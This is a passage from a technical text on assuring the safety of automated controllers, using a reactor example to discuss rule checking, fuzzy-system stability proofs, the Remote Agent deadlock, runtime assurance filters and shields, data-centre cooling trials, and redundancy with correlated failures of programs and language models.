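It still treats warm water as the only cause of weak cooling. If scale builds up in the cooling jacket during the winter, cooling is weak while the water is cold, and the supervisor sets its highest target just when the reactor has the least margin. No checker can find this mistake by examining the rules, because the rules contain nothing about scale. Harper's objection to formal methods, that they cannot show whether the specified behaviour is right, applies here too.

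Explicit rules still allow one useful proof about the plant's commands. Preece reports that the computer scientist John Rushby proposed separating what a knowledge-based system should ideally do, which is often impossible to specify, from its minimum requirements, which include what it must never do. For the supervisor, the minimum requirement might be that the target never exceeds 145 °C. An engineer can confirm this in a minute by reading the four targets that remain in the rules, whereas proving a similar bound for a neural network can take hours of computing.

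Testers can also use the rules to identify which inputs the controller handles the same way, then exercise every rule by simulating one batch for each of the six combinations. But the plant may respond differently to inputs within the same group. For example, water at 21 °C and water at 28 °C both count as warm, but 135 °C may be a safe target only for the cooler water.

### One Lyapunov function for every fuzzy rule

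A fuzzy controller blends the commands of its rules, so the rules are allowed to disagree. Engineers instead need to check whether the blended command keeps the plant stable. They cannot tell this from the rules alone, because a rule such as "if the temperature is high, open the valve wide" does not describe how the plant responds.

The Takagi–Sugeno form adds this information. Each rule covers part of the operating range and gives a linear equation for the plant and controller together. If x is the list of the plant's deviations from its target, the whole model is

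dx/dt = Σ αᵢ(x) Aᵢ x,

where the matrix Aᵢ belongs to rule i and the weight αᵢ(x) is the degree to which that rule applies. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For the reactor, one rule might describe its behaviour around 130 °C and another around 145 °C, with a gradual change from one to the other in between.

The standard test looks for one quadratic Lyapunov function that serves all the rules. It has the form V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. Lee and Kim (2023), in *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems*, give the condition: for every rule i, the matrix

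AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ

must be negative definite, which means that V would fall if rule i applied alone. When the controller blends the rules, the rate at which V changes is the weighted average of the separate rates. An average of negative numbers is negative, so V falls under any blend and the plant settles at its target. Standard optimisation software can search for P efficiently, and 30 rules require only 30 such conditions plus the one on P.

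The result holds only in the range where the model describes the plant. As in the proofs for neural networks, the function also proves that the reactor is safe if one of its level sets lies within that range and separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

Checking that each rule is stable by itself would not be enough. Suppose that x is now a single deviation and that a controller blends two rules,

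x″ + x′ + x = 0 and x″ + x′ + Kx = 0,

the second of which pulls the plant back K times as hard. Each is stable alone for any positive K. But if K is 9, and the controller applies the weak rule while the plant moves away from the target and the strong rule while it returns, each swing is about 22% larger than the last.

The test for a common quadratic function excludes such cases, but it also rejects some stable controllers. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) states that pairs like this one, whose matrices differ by a matrix of rank one, share a quadratic function if and only if their product A₁A₂ has no negative real eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are the solutions of λ² + Kλ + K = 0, so a common quadratic function exists only for K below 4. At K = 6, the plant has a Lyapunov function that isn't quadratic, and each swing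 is about 8% smaller than the last even under the worst possible pattern of blending. The plant remains stable under every blend until K reaches about 6.7.

The test is also conservative because it ignores the weights, as *Novel Stability Criteria for T–S Fuzzy Systems* notes of common-function methods in general. The swings at K = 9 grow only if the controller changes rules according to the direction of motion. If the weights depend only on the distance from the target, the plant behaves like a mass on a spring with friction. The spring may stiffen as it stretches, but friction keeps removing energy, so the plant is stable for any K.

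One less cautious test gives each rule its own matrix Pᵢ and blends these matrices with the same weights as the rules. Engineers then have to bound how fast the weights change, and Lee and Kim prove that a stable plant can still fail the test. Their own test uses the values of the weights at the target. They show that it can confirm stability near the target whenever the plant is exponentially stable there, but the region it covers may be small. *Estimation of Regions of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems via Coordinate-Transformed TS Models* (2025) uses piecewise quadratic functions, which can have a different shape in each part of the range, to estimate how far from the target a plant can start and still settle. In the example, a designer who insists on the simplest test has to keep K below 4, and so gives up a stronger controller that may have been stable.

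### Checking a planner and its executive

A planner works from a domain model, which lists the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. In the reactor's model, "fill" might require an empty vessel below 40 °C and leave a full one. Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding it. A program called a validator goes through the plan one action at a time, updates the predicted state, and rejects the plan if an action's conditions do not hold. This check does not depend on how the planner found the plan, so it also catches faulty plans caused by bugs in the planner's search.

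The validator can miss a mistake in the domain model because it uses the same model as the planner. If the model wrongly lists "vessel is cold" among the effects of draining, the planner will schedule a new fill immediately afterwards and the validator will approve it. Engineers can check a domain model for internal faults much as they check a rule base, for instance by looking for actions whose conditions can never hold. They have to compare the model's predictions with a simulator or plant records to find out whether the effects it lists are true.

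Another program, the executive, carries out the plan. It starts tasks, monitors them and responds when one fails. Several tasks run at the same time, and the order of their steps depends on small differences in timing. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run tries only one. In model checking, engineers describe the program as a model with a finite number of states, and the model checker visits every state that any order of steps can reach. If it finds a state that breaks a requirement, it prints the sequence of steps that led there.

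Engineers can apply the same method to an agent that chooses its actions by explicit reasoning. They let the model's sensors report any value at any moment, and the checker looks for a case in which the agent starts a batch even though its own records show warm water. If there is no such case, the agent always acts properly on its information, though that information may be wrong.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

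The best-known practical test of these ideas is NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a short experiment in May 1999. Its planner produced flexible plans from mission goals, its executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed failures and suggested repairs. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes two attempts to find errors in the executive using the model checker SPIN.

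The first took place in 1997, two years before the flight. The researchers turned about 3,000 lines of the executive's code into a 500-line model by hand, which took 12 person-weeks. The analysis took about another week, and a single run of SPIN took no more than 20 seconds. Of the five errors they found, one only wasted time. The other four came from events happening in an unexpected order, and the executive's programmers thought testing would probably not have found them.

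One of these errors was in a task that monitored differences between the intended and actual state of the spacecraft. The task checked the state, read a counter to see whether any event had occurred in the meantime, and if not, waited for the next event. If an event occurred between reading the counter and starting to wait, the task missed it. The researchers proposed combining these two actions into a single step that no other task could interrupt.

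The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The executive had stopped, although the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. Two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. One of them had missed an event that occurred between checking a counter and starting to wait. This was the same mistake as in 1997, but in a different part of the code.

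More than 300 hours of testing on the flight test bed had never triggered the deadlock. The ground team found the cause that afternoon, and on Friday a new six-hour run achieved the remaining objectives. The team wrote a correction but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. The mission was never at much risk, since a single command could switch off the Remote Agent.

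Meanwhile, the verification researchers tested whether they could find the fault without being told where it was. One group read the executive's code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled those lines over the weekend, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. The test was not entirely blind, because the researchers already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. It therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but not that it would have found the fault in the whole program. The 1997 discovery is better evidence that model checking can find unsuspected faults, because the researchers were not then trying to explain a failure.

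Havelund and colleagues say the earlier work did not prevent the deadlock because its purpose was to evaluate the method, not to approve the Remote Agent, and because the programmers wrote the faulty code after that work had ended. The proof covered only one version of one component. The researchers also simplified the code informally to build the 1997 model, so they could have removed some errors along with the detail, though every error they found in the model was also in the program.

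### Plans written by language models

A language model, a large neural network that generates text, can write plans, rules or control code for a plant. Its output is explicit and as checkable as a person's. If a language model had drafted the supervisor's seven rules, a checker would have found the same conflict between rules 1 and 3. A validator can check its plans, and a model checker can search its code for deadlocks. If engineers generate and check the output once and then freeze it, the language model is only a drafting tool.

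If the language model instead writes a new plan for the reactor every day, safety depends on a checker that examines each plan before use, because the engineers cannot verify the model itself. For example, if 20% of drafts are dangerous and the checker rejects 95% of those but accepts every safe one, 800 safe plans and 10 dangerous ones pass out of 1,000 drafts. One accepted plan in 81 is then dangerous. If the model tries again after each rejection, that makes four or five dangerous plans a year, against a target of one dangerous failure in 10 years. Even if only 1% of drafts were dangerous, the checker would still accept a dangerous plan about every five years.

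The share of plans that a checker rejects is a poor measure of safety because it shows only how often the language model breaks the written rules. Dangerous plans get through when the rules do not exclude them. Running each plan in a simulator can catch some of these, but only if the simulator includes the effect that makes the plan dangerous.

Language models can also translate a requirement from English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. This is convenient, but a wrong translation makes the check worthless. Take the formula

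always (temperature ≥ 145 °C → eventually the valve is fully open).

A plan that opens the valve an hour later would satisfy this sensible-looking safety requirement. In the earlier example, the temperature was rising by 1 °C a second and the valve had to be fully open by 144 °C. If the same language model writes both the plan and the formula, it may misread the requirement the same way both times, and the plan will pass the check. A person who understands the plant therefore has to read the formula, which is much shorter than the plan.

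It is also harder to check whether the rules are true when a language model wrote them. If a person wrote rule 5, an engineer who doubts its target can ask which batches it was based on and look them up. A language model may have produced the number without any data from this reactor, so the engineers have to find supporting measurements themselves or run new trials.

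## Can a simpler mechanism keep an unproven controller within safe limits?

When tests, proofs and rule checks on a controller do not provide enough confidence, engineers can put a simpler mechanism between the controller and the plant, and verify that mechanism instead. The mechanism passes on safe commands and replaces or corrects dangerous ones.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a verified fallback controller that performs less well, and switching logic that selects which one controls the plant. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and its use in aerospace to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

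Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, a check confirms the order in one pass through the list. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program has many bugs.

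A valve command is harder to check than a sorted list because nobody can say what the right command is. Sha's switching logic instead checks the command's possible consequences. It rejects any command that might take the plant to a state from which the fallback controller could not stabilise it, and accepts all others, even wrong ones. In the reactor, the fallback might be to open the coolant valve fully. The network could then choose any opening, as long as opening the valve fully afterwards would still keep the temperature below 150 °C.

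Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the flight conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. This rules out any manoeuvre that only the newer software could handle.

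The fallback has to be simple, not just different from the main controller. According to a summary of Foo's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, dividing development effort among several different versions can raise or lower reliability, and the improvement comes from having a simple, reliable core. A second neural network would therefore be a poor fallback for the first.

### When is it too late to switch?

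Like the earlier reactor at 147 °C, a plant can be within its limit and already beyond saving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. If the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, with a deceleration c, a car at speed v can stop within a distance d only if

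v² ≤ 2cd.

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 125 m to stop. The recoverable region is the set of states in which the car can still stop before the wall, and the switch to the fallback has to happen before the car leaves that region. The region would be larger if the fallback could also steer around the wall.

In the reactor with a five-second delay before the valve takes effect, a temperature T that rises by r °C a second will rise by another 5r after the fallback acts. The temperature sensor may take a second to show the problem and the logic another second to switch, so the switch has to begin while

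T + 7r < 150.

If the temperature rises by 1 °C a second, that means below 143 °C. If commands already on their way to the valve could double the rate of rise, the logic has to use the doubled rate, which lowers the threshold to 136 °C.

Most plants have no such simple formula, but engineers can compute the recoverable region in advance with Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates or reachability analysis. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these methods do not scale well to complex plants, and that the computed region may be much smaller than the true one. If it is, the fallback takes over when the advanced controller could safely have continued.

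Alternatively, a program can simulate the fallback from the current state while the plant is running. The state is recoverable if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a condition that it can safely maintain, such as a car at a standstill or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Because the plant can remain in that condition, a simulation of a few seconds can support a claim that it will stay safe indefinitely. But the simulation usually checks only sample points along the path, and its predictions become less accurate as the recovery manoeuvre gets longer.

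Designers must also decide when to return control to the advanced controller. A latched system keeps the fallback active until the plant meets a release condition, such as ten minutes below 140 °C. An unlatched system switches back as soon as the plant is inside the safe region, so the two controllers may alternate rapidly at its edge.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was a person, but the system needed only the aircraft's path and the height of the ground, so it would have worked the same way if a neural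 network had been flying.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM sets out a general form of it for uncrewed aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard uses the name "complex function" for the unproven part, which may use machine learning or fuzzy logic, and surrounds it with four verified parts:

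- an input manager, which checks that sensor data are in range and consistent with each other;
- a safety monitor, which watches the aircraft or the complex function's output and decides which source of commands to use;
- a switch, which connects exactly one source at a time;
- one or more recovery functions, which serve as fallback controllers.

The monitor uses two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the inner one, the monitor switches to a recovery function. If it crosses the outer one, the protection has failed. The gap between them must allow enough time to detect the problem, select and start a recovery function, switch to it and complete the recovery. In the reactor example, the outer boundary is 150 °C, and the inner one is 143 °C when the temperature rises by 1 °C a second. A wider gap gives more protection but causes more unnecessary switches.

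The protection covers only conditions in which a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it. For example, if the reactor's monitor works with cooling water between 5 and 35 °C but its fallback works only up to 25 °C, the covered range is 5 to 25 °C. The standard forbids using the system outside that range, so the reactor must not run with cooling water at 30 °C, even if the network handles that temperature perfectly.

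Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, explain that the protective parts need the same level of assurance as the function they protect against. If a failure of the complex function could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the strictest level. This is feasible because these parts are simpler. One aim of the standard is that developers can then update the complex function with little recertification. For the reactor, engineers could retrain the network without verifying the protection again.

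The recovery function varies widely across the standard's examples. A learning autopilot has two fallbacks, first an automatic one and then the pilot. A German cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated area.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter changes a dangerous command as little as necessary, so the advanced controller keeps some influence even near the limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a function h of the plant's state that is positive within the limits and zero at the edge. A theorem by the mathematician Nagumo, which Hobbs and colleagues cite, says that under mild conditions the plant stays within the limits if h is never decreasing where it equals zero. A filter that enforced only this would do nothing until the plant reached the edge and would then have to act abruptly. The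 usual condition therefore applies everywhere:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

It allows h to shrink by at most a fixed proportion of its current value per unit of time. After time t, h is still at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never zero. The filter enforces this condition on each command from a controller that may be unproven, whereas a barrier certificate proves a similar claim about a finished controller.

For the reactor, let h = 150 − T, the remaining margin in degrees. Suppose for this calculation that the valve responds at once and that

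dT/dt = a − bu,

where u is the valve opening between 0 and 1. The reaction heats the vessel by a = 2 °C a minute, and a fully open valve removes b = 4 °C a minute. With α = 0.2 per minute, the condition becomes

u ≥ [2 − 0.2(150 − T)] / 4.

The minimum valve opening is 0 at 140 °C, 0.25 at 145 °C and 0.5 at 150 °C. At 145 °C, the filter raises a network command of 0.1 to 0.25 but leaves a command of 0.6 unchanged. Even if the network keeps commanding the valve to shut, a reactor that starts at 140 °C is at 146.3 °C after five minutes and 148.6 °C after ten, and approaches 150 °C without reaching it.

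The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 1 per minute, it would not intervene below 148 °C, which would give the network more freedom but leave less margin for errors and delays. When a controller sets several valves or motors at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

### What can void the guarantee

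The filter needs enough cooling capacity. Suppose that a concentrated feed raises a to 5 °C a minute, and that the filter's formula uses the new value:

| Temperature | Minimum opening, a = 2 | Minimum opening, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 °C | 0 | 0.75 |
| 145 °C | 0.25 | 1 |
| 150 °C | 0.5 | 1.25 |

At 145 °C the valve has to be fully open, but the temperature still rises by 1 °C a minute and reaches the 150 °C limit five minutes later. The condition at the limit requires a valve opening of 1.25, and fully open is 1, so no command can satisfy it and the guarantee no longer holds. The designers need another way to stop the reaction, such as the trip that cuts off the feed, and it has to act early enough to keep the temperature from exceeding 150 °C.

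Like a proof, a filter depends on its model of the plant, and it can fail even when the plant has spare cooling capacity. Suppose warm water reduces b to 3 °C a minute but the formula still uses 4. Opening the valve to 0.67 would hold the reactor at 150 °C, but the filter requires only 0.5, so the temperature rises past the limit at 0.5 °C a minute. If the designers use b = 3 all year, the filter keeps the reactor below 147.5 °C in normal conditions.

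Another danger is a faulty sensor. If deposits make the thermometer read 8 °C low, the filter receives a reading of 142 °C when the reactor is at 150 °C. It then requires an opening of only 0.1, and the temperature continues to rise by 1.6 °C a minute. ASTM's input manager is supposed to detect such faults by comparing independent measurements with a model of how they should behave together. At the reactor, it could compare the thermometer's reading with the heat the coolant carries away, but this would require extra sensors.

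Finally, the protective software has to work whatever the advanced controller does. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching logic, that the fallback always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults considered in the design. If the reactor's network and filter share a processor, an occasional ten-second network computation could delay the filter's command too long. The network and the filter also share the coolant valve, and if it sticks, neither can cool the reactor.

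### Shields for discrete decisions

A shield is a filter for a controller that chooses from a short list of actions, rather than one that can set a valve to any position. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often use shields during reinforcement learning so the program can try actions without causing accidents.

Suppose that the reactor's feed comes in portions, and that four unreacted portions in the vessel could react all at once. Each minute the controller either orders a portion or waits, and an ordered portion arrives a minute later. In any minute the reaction may use up one portion or none. To build the shield, a program works backwards from the danger:

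1. Mark every state with four portions in the vessel as unsafe.
2. Mark every state from which the plant might enter a marked state within a minute, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.
4. In each remaining state, forbid every action that might lead to a marked one.

The result is a table that the shield consults before each order:

| Portions in the vessel | Is another on its way? | May the controller order one? |
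|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Too late |

When the vessel holds two portions and another is on its way, the danger is still two minutes away, but another order could make it unavoidable. The controller can order freely when the vessel holds fewer than two portions. If it tries to place a forbidden order, the shield makes it wait instead.

The guarantee again depends on the model, and the table would be wrong for a feeder that occasionally delivers two portions at once. The number of states can also be too large, since a plant described by ten quantities with ten levels each has 10 billion. A controller trained behind a shield may also come to depend on it. If forbidden orders had no consequences in training, nothing discouraged the controller from attempting them, so it may be unsafe without the shield.

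### Protected controllers in use

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a well-known industrial example, the AI system that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions and any that break the operators' limits, then sends the best remaining action to the data centre. A local control system checks that action against its own limits. If the operators switch off AI control, the site's ordinary rules take over smoothly.

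The reported saving in cooling energy, measured against past performance, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures are the company's own, and an earlier Google claim of a 40% reduction drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Gamble and Gao say they deliberately restricted the system to a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible saving. They do not report how often the fallback took over, so their account does not show how much the protection contributed.

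Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a similar controller in more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tried it at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller considered 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the limits on commands. A group of neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities that also had limits. The controller rejected a combination if the average prediction for any of these quantities, plus a margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks, exceeded the limit. Cooling used 9% less energy than under the existing rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

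Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on commands, such as the lowest permitted setting for the chilled water. They could not guarantee limits on later measurements, because for those their filter relied on predictions from learned models that nobody had verified. The building's management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the existing rules took over when no safe action remained, and that the controller kept to the comfort limits about as well as those rules did. The survey also notes that two field experiments are not a lasting deployment.

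*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, in which a controller trained on recorded data ran for 2,000 hours in a working data centre. The paper reports savings of 14–21% in cooling energy and no violations of any safety or operational limit. By the earlier formula for tests without failures, 2,000 hours support a claim of no more than one violation in about 670 hours, or four weeks, at 95% confidence. That is useful for a data centre but far from enough for the reactor.

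*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a comparison between filtering a controller's commands and adding penalties to its reward. The filtered controller, which had first learned to imitate existing operation, caused far fewer temperature violations than the one trained with penalties and still saved substantial energy. This supports treating safety as a limit, although the imitation may account for part of the improvement.

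Cooling is also a forgiving application, because temperatures change slowly enough that one decision every five minutes is sufficient, and rules that already work are available as a fallback. Even so, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as being at an early stage. These trials provide little evidence about aircraft or fast reactions, where a fallback may have only seconds to act.

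### Does the advanced controller still need assurance?

Unless the protection is perfect, the quality of the advanced controller affects safety as well as performance, because it determines how often the plant relies on the protection and how close to the limit the plant runs. Hobbs and colleagues say that a verified mechanism of this kind guarantees safety whatever controller it protects against, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. But they also say that the mechanism is not a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself, and ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

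The reactor's trip has one hidden failure every 100 years on average, and the engineers test it once a year. If the network needs the trip every day, any hidden failure leads to overheating within a day, so the reactor overheats about once in 100 years. If the network needs the trip once a year, the trip's failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³ per demand gives one overheating in 200 years. If the network needs it once in 10 years, the reactor overheats once in 2,000 years. These figures cover only random hardware failures. If the trip has a design error that appears in certain conditions, a bad network will reach those conditions sooner.

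Training the network for yield makes it more likely to hold the temperature as high as the filter allows. At that temperature, a thermometer error of a few degrees or a small loss of cooling is enough for the temperature to exceed 150 °C. A network that normally ran at 142 °C would leave a margin of eight degrees.

The filter also protects only against dangers for which someone has written a limit. It sets only a minimum valve opening, so it would not prevent the build-up of unreacted material that the hazard analysis found when the valve opens too far. The designers can add a second limit on unreacted material, but the two limits can conflict when the vessel is hot and contains a lot of unreacted material. The first then requires more cooling and the second requires less, and there may be no valve position that satisfies both.

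In practice, developers still test the advanced controller. *LC-Opt* (2025), which provides a simulator for liquid cooling in supercomputers, plans several stages before a learned controller takes over. Developers first train the controller and build its safety limits in simulation, then test it with real control hardware. Next it runs in shadow mode, where it computes commands from live data, but these are only recorded and compared with the existing controller's commands. Like tests on recorded data, shadow mode doesn't show how the controller deals with the results of its own commands.

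Nagarajan and colleagues report a proposal to give partial credit for whatever assurance the complex function already has. If the reactor's network ran for three years without needing the trip, engineers could be 95% confident that it needs the trip no more than once a year. That would reduce the estimated frequency of overheating from once in 100 years to once in 200. Reducing it to once in 2,000 years would require 30 years of operation without needing the trip, to show that the network needs it no more than once in 10 years.

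## Does redundancy work when the redundant parts are learned?

The reactor's trip must fail on no more than 5 in 1,000 demands. If the designers cannot find a thermostat that reliable, they can install two. Each thermostat, with its own sensor and shut-off valve on the feed line, is called a channel. In M-out-of-N voting, written MooN, the plant trips when at least M of its N channels signal a trip. In 1oo2 either of two channels can trip the plant, in 2oo2 both must signal, and in 2oo3 any two of three are enough.

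### How voting changes the numbers

Suppose that each channel has λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour that stay hidden until the next test, and that engineers test it once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. A hidden failure lasts half that time on average, so one channel fails on a share

P₁ = ½λT = 8.8 × 10⁻³

of demands, which is too many. By the formula in Groot (2025), *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, two independent channels in 1oo2 fail on about

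4/3 × P₁² = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

The factor of 4/3 arises because hidden failures build up in both channels over the same year, so they are most likely to coincide just before the test.

A common-cause failure disables both channels at once. The cause might be a shared power supply, a technician who sets both thermostats 10 °C too high, or an attacker who can reach both. If a share β of the dangerous failures has a common cause, Groot's formula adds βP₁ to the pair's probability of failure on demand. With β at 10%, this term is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the pair fails on roughly 10⁻³ of demands, ten times as many as without common-cause failures.

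Channels can also signal a trip when nothing is wrong, and the plant loses a batch with each spurious trip. Suppose each channel does this once in 10 years and takes a day to repair. With 2oo2 or 2oo3 voting, the plant stops only if a second channel signals a false trip within that day. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems*, the usual formulas assume that an alarm reveals every channel that signals a trip alone.

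| Arrangement | Failure to trip, independent | Failure to trip, 10% common cause | Spurious trips, independent | Spurious trips, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | one in 10 years | one in 10 years |
| 1oo2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | one in 5 years | one in 5 years |
| 2oo2 | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 1.7 × 10⁻² | one in 18,000 years | one in 100 years |
| 2oo3 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | one in 6,000 years | one in 100 years |

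2oo3 protects almost as well as 1oo2 and causes far fewer spurious trips, at the price of a third channel.

Common-cause failures limit how much extra channels can help. If the reactor's network needs the trip once a year, the trip may fail on at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. Two independent channels in 1oo2 would meet that target. With a 10% common-cause share they miss it, and a third identical thermostat would not help, because the common-cause failure probability of 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ would remain. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since a cause that disables two channels may leave the third working. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* therefore adjusts the common-cause share to the voting arrangement.

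Engineers can estimate β for ordinary equipment from operating records, as Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) do in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. A newly trained network has no such records, so the best evidence comes from experiments on how often separately made programs fail together.

### Programs written separately

In the classic experiment, from the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). The programs had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random cases. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of these cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs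 would have failed together on about 127 cases, but they did so on 1,255.

Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, all of which were among the 231. Even the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults.

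Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting still helped, with the possible 2oo3 combinations of these programs on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some combinations were less reliable than some single programs, and a plant's owner has to rely on one particular combination.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle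 that contains them.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues conclude that this kind of redundancy is useful, but their figures support a weaker claim. A single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and discarding it would have reduced the average to 173 without any voting. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on an average of 416 cases and at most 419. Voting therefore removed the isolated mistakes but had almost no effect on the widely shared one.

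### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain such results by differences in difficulty between inputs. Consider all the programs that a development method might produce, and write θ(x) for the share of them that fail on input x. If engineers pick two at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

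E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be only (E[θ])². The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose one reactor batch in 100 is hard, 10% of the networks the training method might produce would fail on it, and no network fails on any other batch. A single network then fails in one batch in 1,000. Two networks fail together in 0.01 × 0.1², or one batch in 10,000, whereas they would fail together in only one in a million if their failures were independent. The failure in August was worse because every network trained only on water at 15 °C is likely to fail with water at 28 °C, so θ is close to 1, and ten such networks fail together about as often as one fails alone.

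In an example that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, five with a majority vote would reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but under their model it takes 17. Adding programs can even make failure more likely. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a majority vote of three programs is wrong 65% of the time.

Designers can respond by forcing the programs to differ. Littlewood and colleagues describe a version of the model in which two methods, A and B, have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B. The covariance of the two functions replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If a network from method A fails only with warm water and one from method B fails only with a fouled sensor, they can fail together only when both conditions occur. However, a method that differs greatly from A may also produce much worse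 networks, in which case two networks from A can be safer.

Designers cannot assume that the covariance is favourable without measuring it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high, because joint failures are then so rare that observing them takes as long as testing the whole system.

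### How often do neural networks fail together?

Networks trained separately often learn from similar data, which can make them fail on the same inputs. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rates or more. In the larger collection, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement and sharing an architecture with about 8, so choosing models with different developers and architectures removes only part of the problem. More accurate models, which designers would naturally choose for a vote, also agreed more often on their errors.

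These percentages measure how similar the errors are, not how often both models err on the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors are independent.

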